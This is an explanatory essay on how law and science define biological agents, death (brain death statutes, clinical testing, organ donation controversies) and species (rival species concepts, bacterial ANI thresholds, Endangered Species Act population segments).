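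Employers' duties depend on how dangerous an agent is. The directive sorts agents into four risk groups by how severe a disease they cause, how likely it is to spread and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Group 3 includes both the plague bacterium and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, while the Ebola virus is in group 4. These groups are useful to a laboratory manager choosing ventilation and protective clothing, though a virologist would not classify agents this way.

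The directive also lists agents by name, which helps with borderline cases. Prions, which cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, are misfolded proteins with no genes. They spread by making normal proteins misfold, and because the list includes them, lawyers don't have to settle whether that counts as replication.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing particular agents. The ban covers toxins such as ricin, a poison from castor beans, which are not alive by any definition. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify making tonnes of it that way. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers agents that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972.

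But a purpose is much harder to check than a name on a list, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which included anthrax and smallpox. A more precise definition of "biological agent" would not have prevented this, because the convention already clearly covered both.

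## How did law and medicine settle when a person is dead?

Most legal systems kept the old definition of death and added a second one. Doctors can declare a person dead because heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good, or because the brain has stopped working for good. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) puts brain-based declarations at under 0.5 per cent of all deaths in the United States and about 2 per cent of deaths in hospitals. But the brain-based criterion determines when surgeons may take organs from a body whose heart is still beating, and often whether a hospital may switch off a ventilator when the family objects. The two-part definition has lasted more than fifty years, although the tests American doctors use no longer match the wording of their law.

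### Why a heartbeat stopped being enough

Before mechanical ventilators, doctors rarely had to ask whether death depended on the heart or the brain. When someone's heart and breathing stopped, the brain died within minutes, and when the brain died, breathing stopped and the heart soon did too. After ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s, a patient's heart could keep beating after the brain had died. The heart has its own pacemaker, so it can beat without signals from the brain if a machine keeps air moving through the lungs. In 1959 the French physicians Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in this state and called it *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma".

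American courts still relied on the heart and lungs. In 1957 a car accident in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith and left his wife, Lucy, in a coma for 17 days before she died. A petitioner argued that the two had died at the same moment because she never regained consciousness. The state's supreme court dismissed the claim in 1958 and considered it beyond serious dispute that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

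The first human heart transplant, in Cape Town in December 1967, made the problem urgent. A heart deteriorates quickly without oxygen, so surgeons prefer to remove it while it is still beating. But under the old criterion, a donor with a beating heart was alive. The bioethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that people wondered whether the early donors were already dead or whether removing their hearts killed them.

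### The Harvard committee

Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist, persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee on the definition of death. Most of its 13 members were physicians, including Joseph Murray, who had performed the first successful kidney transplant. The committee's report that August, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". The committee gave two reasons. The first was that better resuscitation was leaving some patients with a beating heart but a ruined brain, which was a burden on them, their families, the hospitals and other patients who needed the beds. The second was that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

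The committee described four signs:

1. The patient is completely unresponsive, even to intense pain.
2. Doctors see no movement or breathing for at least an hour. If the patient is on a ventilator, they switch it off for three minutes and watch for any effort to breathe.
3. The patient has no reflexes. For example, the pupils stay wide in bright light, and the eyes don't move when a doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ears.
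4. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, is flat. The committee thought this valuable as confirmation but did not insist on it where no machine was available.

Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2 °C and drugs such as barbiturates, because a cold or heavily sedated patient can show the same signs.

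These tests were meant to show that a brain had permanently stopped working. The committee gave little argument that a person with such a brain is dead. It wrote that an organ with no possibility of functioning again "is for all practical purposes dead", but that is equally true of a kidney, and people whose kidneys fail are not dead. The argument needs a concept of death that explains why the brain is different. Truog made much the same objection in the Harvard Gazette interview, saying that the committee could identify patients who would never wake up, but that it is not obvious that such a patient has died.

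Neither of the committee's reasons fills this gap, because both explain only why a new criterion would be useful. The first reason was also not a strong argument for changing the definition. The committee cited a 1957 address in which Pope Pius XII said that doctors need not continue extraordinary treatment in hopeless cases. By that reasoning, they could switch off the ventilator of a patient who was still alive, as American hospitals now routinely do with a family's agreement. Only the second reason, transplants, required the patient to be dead first. The philosopher Hans Jonas, an early critic, would have let doctors stop treatment but objected to moving the boundary of death so that surgeons could take the organs.

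The committee was also concerned about doctors' legal position. It advised them to declare death before turning off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was legally still alive. It also wanted the doctors who declared death to have no part in any later transplant.

### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

The Harvard committee expected that legislatures would not need to act, because courts left the question of death to doctors. But Kansas passed a statute in 1970, and about 25 states had followed by the end of the decade. The statutes' wording varied, which caused substantial confusion, according to *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981). National associations of lawyers and doctors agreed on a common text with the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states. The text appears in the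 conference's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), which the American Bar Association approved in February 1981.

The operative part has only two sentences. Under the first, a person is dead after either of two things:

- "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions";
- "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing. The second sentence requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

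The two criteria are alternatives, so most people are still declared dead under the old one, and doctors assess the brain only when a machine hides the usual signs. The words "entire brain" rule out a broader criterion that some philosophers favoured, the permanent loss of consciousness. A patient in a persistent vegetative state seems to have no awareness but breathes unaided because the brainstem still works. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws said in a note to the Act that this condition is not a valid basis for declaring death. They did not explain in the note why losing the whole brain amounts to death. The drafters reported "no essential disagreement on policy", and legislatures probably found it easier to pass wording that left out the philosophy.

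According to Pope's *Brain Death Statutes*, 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the Act, and the other 16 have substantially similar rules through legislation or court decisions.

The phrase "accepted medical standards" has allowed doctors to change the tests without asking 50 state legislatures to amend the law. Neurologists published national guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 2010. Four medical societies, representing neurologists, paediatricians, child neurologists and intensive care specialists, then issued a joint guideline for adults and children, announced in the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023). The table compares the joint guideline's tests for adults with the committee's.

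| | Harvard, 1968 | US guideline, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest body temperature for testing | 32.2 °C | 36 °C |
| Time off the ventilator | 3 minutes | Usually 8 to 10 minutes, until carbon dioxide reaches a set level |
| EEG | Recommended as confirmation | Not recommended |
| Repeat examination | After at least 24 hours | Optional |
| Reflexes from the spinal cord | Usually absent | Allowed |

Some of these changes make the tests stricter and others looser. Doctors now accept spinal reflexes because the spinal cord is not part of the brain, so a leg can twitch after the brain has stopped working. The Act's wording allowed for all of these changes.

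### The examination today

The recommendations below are from Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023), which reproduces the joint guideline. Suppose an adult's heart stopped for twenty minutes, and she is now on a ventilator and does not respond to anything.

**Cause.** Doctors must know what injured her brain, and the injury must be catastrophic, permanent and of a kind known to lead to brain death. A brain scan should be consistent with this. If they can't find a cause, they must not start testing, even if she appears dead.

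Under the guideline, doctors should wait at least 24 hours after an injury from lack of oxygen before making the diagnosis, or 48 hours for a child under two. The guideline does not allow the diagnosis in premature babies who have not yet reached 37 weeks.

Doctors must rule out conditions that can look like death. The patient's temperature must be at least 36 °C, and her systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) must be at least 100 mmHg. If she has had sedatives and doctors can't measure the level in her blood, they wait at least five half-lives, by which time about 3 per cent of the drug remains. They also check that no drug has paralysed her muscles.

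To examine a patient for brain death, a doctor shines a light in both her eyes, turns her head, runs cold water into her ears, touches the surface of each eye, and stimulates her throat and windpipe to see if she gags or coughs. The doctor also applies painful pressure to her head, trunk and limbs. If any response comes from the brain, the patient is alive and the process ends.

**Apnoea test.** The last step checks whether rising carbon dioxide makes her breathe. The gas builds up in the blood of anyone who isn't breathing, and a working brainstem responds by triggering a breath. Doctors give her pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and check that her carbon dioxide starts in the normal range, a pressure of 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Then they stop the ventilator and watch her chest, while still supplying oxygen to protect her organs.

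After eight to ten minutes they test her blood. The result fits brain death if she has taken no breath, her carbon dioxide has reached at least 60 mm Hg and risen by at least 20, and her blood pH has fallen below 7.30. If she started at 44, for example, her carbon dioxide must reach 64. They stop the test if she takes even one breath, or if her blood pressure or oxygen falls dangerously low.

Carbon dioxide typically rises by about 3 mm Hg a minute during the test, so the three minutes Harvard specified would have raised her level from 40 to only about 50. A weak but living brainstem might not have responded to that.

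If doctors can't complete part of the examination, for example because of severe facial injuries, they may use a scan that shows whether blood is reaching the brain. Otherwise, they record the time of death as the moment the laboratory reports the final blood result. Nobody thinks the patient died at that moment, but a death certificate needs a time, and this one is easy to verify.

### Britain, New Jersey and Japan

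The United Kingdom has no statute that defines death. British doctors have used a brainstem criterion since the 1970s, and courts have accepted it. Under the current code of practice from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, in effect since January 2025, a person is dead once they have lost both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, with no prospect of regaining either. Both require the brainstem, so British doctors don't have to show that the rest of the brain has stopped working.

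American and British doctors use similar bedside tests, because nearly all of the tests check the brainstem. The difference matters when a stroke destroys the brainstem but spares some of the brain above it. Under the American guideline, doctors should use a scan to check that the upper brain has suffered catastrophic damage too. British doctors could declare such a patient dead without that finding, though their guidance has long included advice to be particularly cautious in these cases.

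New Jersey's 1991 law requires doctors to wait until the heart and breathing stop before declaring death if they have reason to believe that a brain-based declaration would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Some Orthodox Jews, for example, hold that a person with a beating heart is alive. The law also stops health insurers from refusing cover because of such beliefs.

In Japan, distrust of brain death goes back to 1968, when prosecutors investigated the surgeon who performed the country's first heart transplant over whether his donor had really been dead. Japan's 1997 Organ Transplant Law allowed doctors to declare brain death only if the patient had agreed in writing to both the diagnosis and donation, and the family did not object. A revision in force since 2010 lets families consent if the patient left no refusal. In practice, doctors still legally declare brain death only when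 the patient is going to donate organs.

| Patient on a ventilator | Most US states | UK | New Jersey, with a religious objection | Japan, not a donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain has stopped working | Dead | Dead | Alive | Alive, in practice |
| Brainstem destroyed, upper brain partly working | Alive | Dead | Alive | Alive |

A biologist would find it odd that a patient who is legally dead in New York could become legally alive by being moved to New Jersey. Lawmakers have tolerated the exemption because few families use it and the rule for everyone else stays the same. Japan's arrangement is harder to defend as an account of death, since two patients whose brains are in the same condition differ in legal status if only one is a donor. But it allowed transplants to begin in a country where many people rejected the idea of brain death.

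Without a statute, British judges have to decide cases that the doctors' code doesn't resolve. In 2022 doctors could not complete the tests on Archie Battersbee, a 12-year-old with a severe brain injury, and a judge declared him dead on the balance of probabilities from other evidence. Thumma and colleagues recount that the Court of Appeal sent the case back, noting that no medical witness had diagnosed death. A second judge instead decided whether more treatment was in the boy's interests, which did not require ruling on whether he was dead.

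### Functions that persist

The American criterion requires that *all* functions of the entire brain have ceased, but the standard tests don't check all of them. The hypothalamus, a part of the brain, helps produce a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without this hormone, a patient passes litres of dilute urine. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still control the concentration of their urine. Under Guideline Central's text, doctors may declare death even with evidence that the brain still regulates hormones in this way.

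*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, a critique of current practice, argues that this plainly conflicts with the statute. Defenders can reply that the Act means only functions that doctors can observe in an examination, but the effect of hormone regulation on urine output is also observable. They can say that hormone regulation is too minor to count, which may be right as biology but is hard to reconcile with the word "all". Or they can appeal to the Act's "accepted medical standards", but that phrase governs how doctors determine that the brain has stopped functioning, and it would be strange if it also let them change which functions must stop.

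In 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court considered the case of Aden Hailu, a student whose doctors had declared her brain dead under the neurologists' guidelines even though earlier EEGs had shown electrical activity. The judges doubted that the hospital had shown that the guidelines satisfied the Act. Nevada's legislature responded in 2017 by writing the guidelines into its statute.

A different challenge concerns the reason for treating brain death as death. A presidential commission that backed the 1981 Act had reasoned that an organism dies when it stops working as an integrated whole, and that the brain does the integrating. Doctors at the time expected the hearts of brain-dead patients to stop within days, whatever the treatment. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a survey of medical literature and news reports in which he found about 175 patients whose bodies had survived for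 at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. About 80 lasted two weeks or more, and seven lasted at least six months. One boy, who had lost his brain function to meningitis at age four, lived on a ventilator for about twenty years. He grew, healed from wounds and fought off infections. An autopsy found no recognisable brain tissue.

Shewmon's sources varied in quality, and some patients may not have met a strict standard for brain death. Long survival is also rare, partly because most hospitals stop treatment. But a few well-documented cases are enough to refute the general claim that a body cannot function as an integrated whole without a brain.

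Jahi McMath's case raised doubts about the tests as well. In December 2013, when she was 13, she bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Two hospital doctors and an independent court-appointed expert found her brain dead, and California issued a death certificate. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the exemption allowed her treatment to continue. She went through puberty there and died in June 2018 of complications from liver failure, after which New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

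Shewmon examined her, studied her family's videos and concluded that she had at times moved when asked. If he was right, she no longer met the criterion, even if the doctors in Oakland had done every test correctly. Other neurologists thought the movements were probably spinal reflexes. Nobody repeated the full examination, including the apnoea test, during those years, so the dispute remains unresolved.

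Hospitals have also applied the standard unevenly. In a 2016 study, the neurologist David Greer and colleagues reviewed 492 American hospital policies on brain death. Only about a third required expertise in neurology or neurosurgery, 150 did not specify who could make the determination, and just over half told doctors to rule out low blood pressure. *Variability in Diagnosing Brain Death at an Academic Medical Center* notes that the guidelines were revised in 2010 partly because of earlier findings that adherence was loose. The meaning of "accepted medical standards" has therefore varied from one hospital to the next, though lax policies don't prove that doctors made wrong diagnoses, since many probably did more than the policy required. Variation was still a concern in May 2026, when *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults*, by Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues,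 set out a framework for teaching the examination.

### Restarting a donor's circulation

The older criterion also raises difficulties. About half of deceased organ donors in the United States are now declared dead under it, according to AOPO, which represents the organisations that recover organs. Typically, a family agrees to withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery, the heart stops, and surgeons wait before removing organs. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network (OPTN), announces a minimum wait of five minutes in *OPTN Board Approves Policy Changes for Donation after Circulatory Death*.

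After five minutes the heart is very unlikely to restart by itself, but a medical team might still be able to restart it. The Act requires that circulation has stopped irreversibly, whereas at this point it has perhaps only stopped permanently, in the sense that nobody will try to restore it. Most doctors have accepted this as close enough. The difference became harder to ignore with normothermic regional perfusion. Minutes after death is declared, surgeons block the arteries to the head, and the team then attaches a pump to the body to send blood through the organs again and keep them healthy.

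The dead donor rule allows surgeons to remove vital organs only from the dead. If a donor is dead because circulation has stopped, restoring it before removing the organs would seem to undo the death. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that surgeons who do this are "taking organs from people who are no longer dead".

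One reply is that circulation mattered all along because the brain dies without it, as the Harvard committee had suggested. On that view, pumping blood through a liver inside a body is no different from pumping it through a liver in a box, provided that none reaches the brain. But this makes the donor's death depend on the brain, and nobody has examined the donor for brain death. The brain may still be able to recover after five minutes without blood, and blocking the arteries to the brain ensures that it will not. The surgeons therefore help cause the condition that is supposed to make their work permissible.

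The blocking can also fail. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life" when blood reached the brain. In HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, the network's president urged surgeons to cut and drain the arteries as well as close them. He also told them not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide movement, and to return a donor who shows signs of life to the original medical team.

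The network's board approved its first national policy on the procedure on 6 November 2026, effective 6 December. The policy contains similar precautions, but Morgan doubts that it adds much because most surgeons already take them. Raymond Lynch, who directs HRSA's transplant division, considers the procedure ethical and safe if done properly, and points to the shortage of organs. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for one. The precautions reduce the risk that a donor's brain revives, but leave Ross's question about what makes the donor dead unanswered.

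### Why the revision stopped

The commissioners' organisation, now called the Uniform Law Commission, tried to bring the Act into line with practice. In June 2023 it circulated a draft with two options (Uniform Law Commission, 2023). One kept the existing wording. The other changed "irreversible" to "permanent" in both criteria and replaced the loss of all brain functions with three findings: coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes.

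Those findings are the ones doctors test for, so the second option would have removed the conflict over hormones. It would also have moved the law close to an operational definition, in which death by the brain criterion is whatever the examination detects. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops' conference objected to this move, arguing that the new wording would replace whole brain death with "partial brain death", and asked the commission to keep the old standard (NCBC and USCCB, 2023).

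Doctors were also divided. The neurologist Ariane Lewis surveyed the positions of 41 organisations and found that most of the medical organisations wanted the law revised to match medical standards, according to NYU Langone. But in *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death* (2023), the American College of Physicians supported only a clarification of the existing Act and otherwise reaffirmed it.

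In September 2023 the drafting committee's leaders told participants that they were pausing the work and would schedule no more meetings. In their email, quoted by Heartland Daily News, they wrote that they still hoped "mid-level principles" would emerge, presumably meaning rules that people could accept without agreeing on what death is. Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, later explained that a broadly acceptable text would take more time, and that revising an existing statute raises different problems from writing the first one. The 1980 drafters were offering consistency to states whose laws already conflicted, whereas a 2023 revision that only some states adopted would have brought the conflicts back.

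The medical societies published their joint guideline less than three weeks after the pause. It uses "permanent" where the Act has "irreversible", and it lets doctors declare death even if the brain still regulates hormones, so it gave them much of what the second option would have put into law. Adoption has continued piecemeal. ISMA's *New definition of brain death adopted* reports that Indiana's state medical association repealed its older policies on brain death and endorsed the guideline in April 2026. Despite that headline, the legal definition has not changed. Doctors have been able to keep working, but the gap between the guideline and the Act has widened, and a judge may one day have to decide which prevails.

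### Is a brain-dead patient really dead?

People who understand death as the loss of an organism's integration can still disagree about whether brain-dead patients are dead. Shewmon once defended brain death on this basis and now uses the same concept to argue that these patients are alive. In 2008 a presidential council accepted much of his evidence but offered a new rationale for treating brain death as death. It argued that a living organism must engage with its surroundings to get what it needs, and that a human being does so by being conscious or by having a drive to breathe. A patient with total brain failure has lost both. This rationale is close to the British view, and it fits the clinical examination well because the apnoea test checks for the drive to breathe. It is less clear why consciousness and the drive to breathe should matter more than healing a wound or going through puberty,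 except that brain-dead patients lack the first two.

Seema Shah, Truog and Franklin Miller argued in a 2011 paper that brain death is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a good purpose although it is false. Shah has compared it with legal blindness. Many legally blind people can see a little, but treating them as blind gets them help they need. Similarly, the law treats brain-dead patients as dead because they will never wake up and their organs can save others. The three think removing those organs is largely ethical, but that the public should know the donors are not biologically dead. They propose that lawmakers openly acknowledge the fiction as a second-best solution, because they doubt legislatures would soon let surgeons take vital organs from living people.

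Defenders of the present standard reject the comparison. Greer, who led work on the 2023 guideline, told ISMA that people do not recover from brain death, and described it as a state in which doctors "cannot observe or elicit any clinical signs of brain function". For most families and hospitals, the reliability of that prognosis matters more than the theory behind it. But doctors cannot show from a prognosis that a patient is already dead, since many dying patients will never recover either.

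The fiction argument explains the history better than the alternatives. Harvard's committee began with practical needs, the drafters of the Act left out the philosophy, and defenders replaced the original rationale when evidence contradicted it. But admitting the fiction would cause problems. Some families might refuse donation if they heard that the donor was biologically alive, and under the dead donor rule, a surgeon who accepted that description could not remove the heart.

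## How do biologists and conservation law work with rival definitions of species?

Biologists use more than twenty definitions of "species" and have never agreed on one. Specialists usually pick whichever suits the organisms they study, and the US Endangered Species Act works without specifying which one applies. The disagreement still causes problems, because a change of definition can split one common species into several rare ones.

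### Three concepts and their difficult cases

The biological species concept, which the ornithologist Ernst Mayr popularised from 1942 onwards, defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed in nature but not with other such groups. This definition works well when appearances are misleading. *Species, Concepts of* (Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana, 2022) describes swallowtail butterflies whose females come in several forms, each mimicking a different foul-tasting butterfly. Anyone going by looks might count each form as a species, but they all belong to one interbreeding group.

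The biological species concept does not work for organisms that never mate. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic water animals that reproduce without sex, still fall into groups that biologists can recognise. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who helped develop the concept, concluded that asexual organisms could not have species.

Ring species are also hard to classify. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a chain of populations around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but where the two ends of the chain meet, the salamanders live side by side but mostly don't interbreed. The ends look like two species, yet there is no obvious place along the chain to divide them.

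Phylogenetic concepts define species by ancestry. In an influential version by the ornithologist Joel Cracraft, a species is the smallest group with a shared line of descent that biologists can reliably tell apart from other groups. *New perspectives on the nature of species* argues for this approach partly because it applies to populations that never meet, such as birds on two distant islands. Nobody can observe whether those birds would interbreed in the wild. Putting them in a cage together proves little, since many species that stay separate in nature hybridise in captivity.

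The drawback of Cracraft's definition is that a reliable difference can be tiny, even a single letter of DNA. Some species of *Heliconius* butterfly have more than 30 geographical races, all easy to tell apart. Under a strict reading of the definition, each race would count as a separate species.

The ecological concept, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976, defines a species by its niche, roughly the resources it uses and the conditions it lives in. Van Valen had in mind oaks, which often hybridise when different kinds grow together but remain recognisably distinct, probably because each kind suits different conditions. The concept also works for rotifers, since competition has very likely eliminated the intermediate forms. It works less well for plant-eating insects. Populations of one insect may specialise on different host plants and so occupy different niches, but they can often still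 interbreed, and taxonomists usually leave them in one species.

Biologists have proposed many more species concepts. *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (De Queiroz, 2005) counts 24 in a list that the biologist Richard Mayden published in 1997, and notes that a third were less than ten years old at the time. *Species Concepts in Modern Literature* (Wilkins, 2006) counts 22 in the same list and summarises 26. The two counts of Mayden's list differ, evidently because species concepts are themselves hard to classify.

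### One concept, with the others as evidence

In 1998 Kevin de Queiroz, a zoologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed a way to reconcile the concepts, and he restated it in a widely cited 2007 paper. Suppose a river changes course and splits a population in two. Over many generations the two halves may come to look different, adapt to different conditions and lose the ability to interbreed. In *Ernst Mayr and the Modern Concept of Species*, de Queiroz (2005) points out that these changes happen at different times and not necessarily in a regular order. Under each rival concept, one of these changes marks the point when one species becomes two.

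As one lineage splits into two, everybody agrees that there is one species before the first change and two after the last. De Queiroz calls the period in between a grey zone, where the number of species depends on the species concept used.

De Queiroz's solution is to require only that a species be a "separately evolving metapopulation lineage". A metapopulation is a set of connected populations, and a lineage is that set followed through time. Distinct looks, a separate niche or an inability to interbreed are then evidence that two lineages have separated. A species can lack any of these traits, just as an embryo is an organism although it is not yet an adult.

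De Queiroz distinguishes the concept of a species from the criteria for identifying one, much as discussions of death distinguish the concept of death from the criterion that shows it has occurred. He argues that biologists had mistaken rival criteria for rival concepts. *On the failure of modern species concepts* blames Mayr for calling procedures for identifying species "concepts". Zachos, a zoologist, also regards about 30 of the published concepts as identification criteria.

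This removes much unnecessary argument, since an ecologist and a geneticist can now combine their findings without refuting each other's definitions. Taxonomists have taken up the idea. *The taxonomy of Cyrtodactylus consobrinus*, a study of geckos from Southeast Asia, first used DNA to find populations that might be separate lineages, then checked whether the animals' measurements and colour patterns supported the same divisions.

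But somebody still has to decide when two lineages are separate. Mallet and colleagues complain that de Queiroz "sidesteps the whole issue of species definition". They consider "evolutionary independence" too vague to apply to populations that still exchange genes. Two kinds of European fire-bellied toad, for example, blend completely in most places where they meet but remain distinct in others, so whether they look like one species or two depends on the location.

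Genetic tests have not removed the need for judgement. One type of statistical method compares the histories of many genes to find populations that have evolved separately, and it can readily divide living humans into several species. The developers of one such method have since agreed that it detects populations, and that deciding which populations are species requires an additional cut-off. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World*, a large study of morning glories and their relatives, adopts de Queiroz's concept but accepts that some cases come down to "taxonomic judgement".

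De Queiroz also accepts consequences that many taxonomists would find hard to work with. Two lineages that nobody can tell apart would be separate species as long as they evolve separately, and two species could later fuse into one. The proposal also doesn't settle how to treat rotifers, because biologists disagree about whether asexual organisms form the kind of lineage it requires.

Mallet and colleagues say they are biased towards Darwin's view that species have no clear boundaries. They would prefer biologists to agree on practical cut-offs, as scientists did for the metre and the kilogram. They think species are fairly objective in one place at one time, but much less so across continents or millions of years. The grey zone remains on either view, and de Queiroz's main achievement is to explain why biologists disagree about cases within it.

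### A number for bacteria

Microbiologists have adopted a cut-off of this kind. Bacteria reproduce by dividing and sometimes pick up genes from distant relatives, so they are hard to sort by breeding or ancestry. For decades microbiologists relied on DNA hybridisation. They heated the DNA of two strains until its paired strands separated, mixed the strands and measured how well those from different strains paired up. In 1987 an expert committee recommended treating strains with about 70 per cent relatedness or more as one species. The figure was convenient and roughly matched the groups microbiologists already recognised, but no theory predicted it.

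Hybridisation was laborious, but once sequencing became cheap, researchers could compare genomes directly. The usual measure is average nucleotide identity (ANI), the average percentage of matching DNA letters in the stretches that two genomes share. Microbiologists settled on a threshold of about 95 per cent because it corresponds to the old hybridisation threshold of 70 per cent, so they could change the test while keeping most existing species classifications.

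The 95 per cent rule works only for the organisms it was chosen for. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1 per cent of the positions where their DNA can be lined up, so the rule would put them in one species.

Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, tested whether the 95 per cent line corresponds to anything in nature. They wrote a program that cuts one genome into pieces 3,000 letters long, finds the best match for each piece in another genome and averages the results. They then compared about 90,000 genomes from a public database with one another, which made 8 billion pairs. Most pairs were either very similar or quite distant, and only 0.2 per cent fell between 83 and 95 per cent identity.

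The line also agreed well with existing names. Of the pairs that shared a species name, 98.5 per cent were at least 95 per cent identical, and 93.1 per cent of the pairs that were at least 95 per cent identical shared a name. Most of the exceptions paired *Escherichia coli* with *Shigella*, which causes a type of dysentery. *Shigella* belongs in *E. coli* by its genome, but doctors have kept the separate name because it is useful to them.

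Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, objected that a nearly empty gap does not prove that bacteria form separate clusters. They simulated 3,000 genomes with continuous diversity and no species boundaries, and only 0.11 per cent of pairs were between 83 and 95 per cent identical. Any genome has far more distant relatives than close ones, so intermediate pairs will always be a tiny share of the total. For the same reason, very few random pairs of people are second cousins, even though families are not separate groups.

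This is a good objection to the 0.2 per cent figure. Biased sampling might explain why so many pairs lie above 95 per cent, which the objection alone does not. Microbiologists have sequenced dangerous bacteria thousands of times, and may have thrown away odd specimens that didn't fit a known species. Jain and colleagues conceded that such biases might account for part of the gap. When they took only five genomes from each of 750 species, the gap became less pronounced.

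Critics went further and kept only one or two genomes per species, and the gap between the two clusters of values disappeared, as Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) recount in their reply. But keeping one genome from each group defined by the 95 per cent rule removes every pair above 95 per cent, so the one-genome version of the test could hardly have shown two clusters.

Samples taken directly from the environment are better evidence, because nobody has chosen which microbes to grow. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports distinct species in lakes on different continents, though earlier work on marine bacteria suggested more continuous variation at a global scale. The gap between species is probably real for many bacteria, but there is less reason to think it is universal.

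Even a real gap does not settle which groups to call species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* compared 18,123 complete genomes and found another gap, between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent ANI. About a third as many pairs of genomes fell in that range as an even spread would have produced. Microbiologists could have drawn the species line there, but they use this gap to define smaller units within species.

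Borderline cases also remain. The US database that stores most of these genomes uses a threshold of 96 per cent, not 95. According to *Major genetic discontinuity and novel toxigenic species in Clostridioides difficile taxonomy*, one branch of *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, scores between 95.9 and 96.2 per cent against a reference strain, so its members fall on both sides of the database's threshold. Still, two laboratories that use the same threshold and software will nearly always agree, which makes the method more consistent than the phylogenetic concept is for zoologists.

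### Half as many species again

In animals and plants, the choice of concept can change the number of species considerably. In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) collected published cases in which researchers had classified the same group under both a phylogenetic concept and another one. They found 48 per cent more species under the phylogenetic concept, with smaller populations and ranges. These groups may not be typical, since researchers are more likely to reclassify organisms whose status is already in doubt. But Mallet and colleagues report that the number of recognised primate species has doubled, mostly because taxonomists reclassified known subspecies or populations as species.

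Smaller populations matter because conservationists judge the risk of extinction partly by population size. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, can class a declining species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 10,000 mature animals. Suppose a declining antelope has 12,000 mature animals, spread equally over three regions. It is above the limit as one species, but if taxonomists split it into three species of 4,000, each falls below the limit.

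This gives people who want to protect an animal a reason to favour splitting it into more species. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* discusses whether conservation aims are already influencing taxonomy. Splitting can also do harm if a fixed budget has to cover more species, or if managers separate small populations that would be healthier if they interbred.

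For *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, researchers questioned the leaders of the expert groups that assess extinction risk. Most ignored debates about how to define a species, although theoretical differences did matter for some groups, particularly mammals and birds. In some groups a single expert decided what counted as a species, while others had committees or relied on outside lists.

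### Protecting more than species

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 avoids much of this problem by protecting groups smaller than a species. Its definition of "species" in the U.S. Code includes any subspecies of animal or plant, and "any distinct population segment of any species of vertebrate fish or wildlife", but does not explain what a species is. A biologist would not define a species to include parts of species, but the definition makes sense in a law meant to prevent extinctions, because it lets officials act before an animal has declined everywhere.

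Congress added the phrase "distinct population segment" in 1978, and scientists did not commonly use it. The two agencies that administer the Act interpreted it in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996). The policy has three tests:

1. **Discreteness.** The population is markedly separate from others of its kind for physical, physiological, ecological or behavioural reasons. Alternatively, an international border divides it from them, and the countries differ significantly in how they manage or protect the animal.
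2. **Significance.** The population matters to the species or subspecies it belongs to. For example, it may live in an unusual setting, differ markedly in its genes, or leave a large gap in the range if it disappears.
3. **Status.** The population would count as endangered or threatened if it were a species.

Bald eagles show why the agencies wanted this power. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, when the policy came out, the birds were healthy in Alaska but still threatened in the lower 48 states, where they had nearly died out. If the agencies had judged them as a single species, the birds might not have looked threatened.

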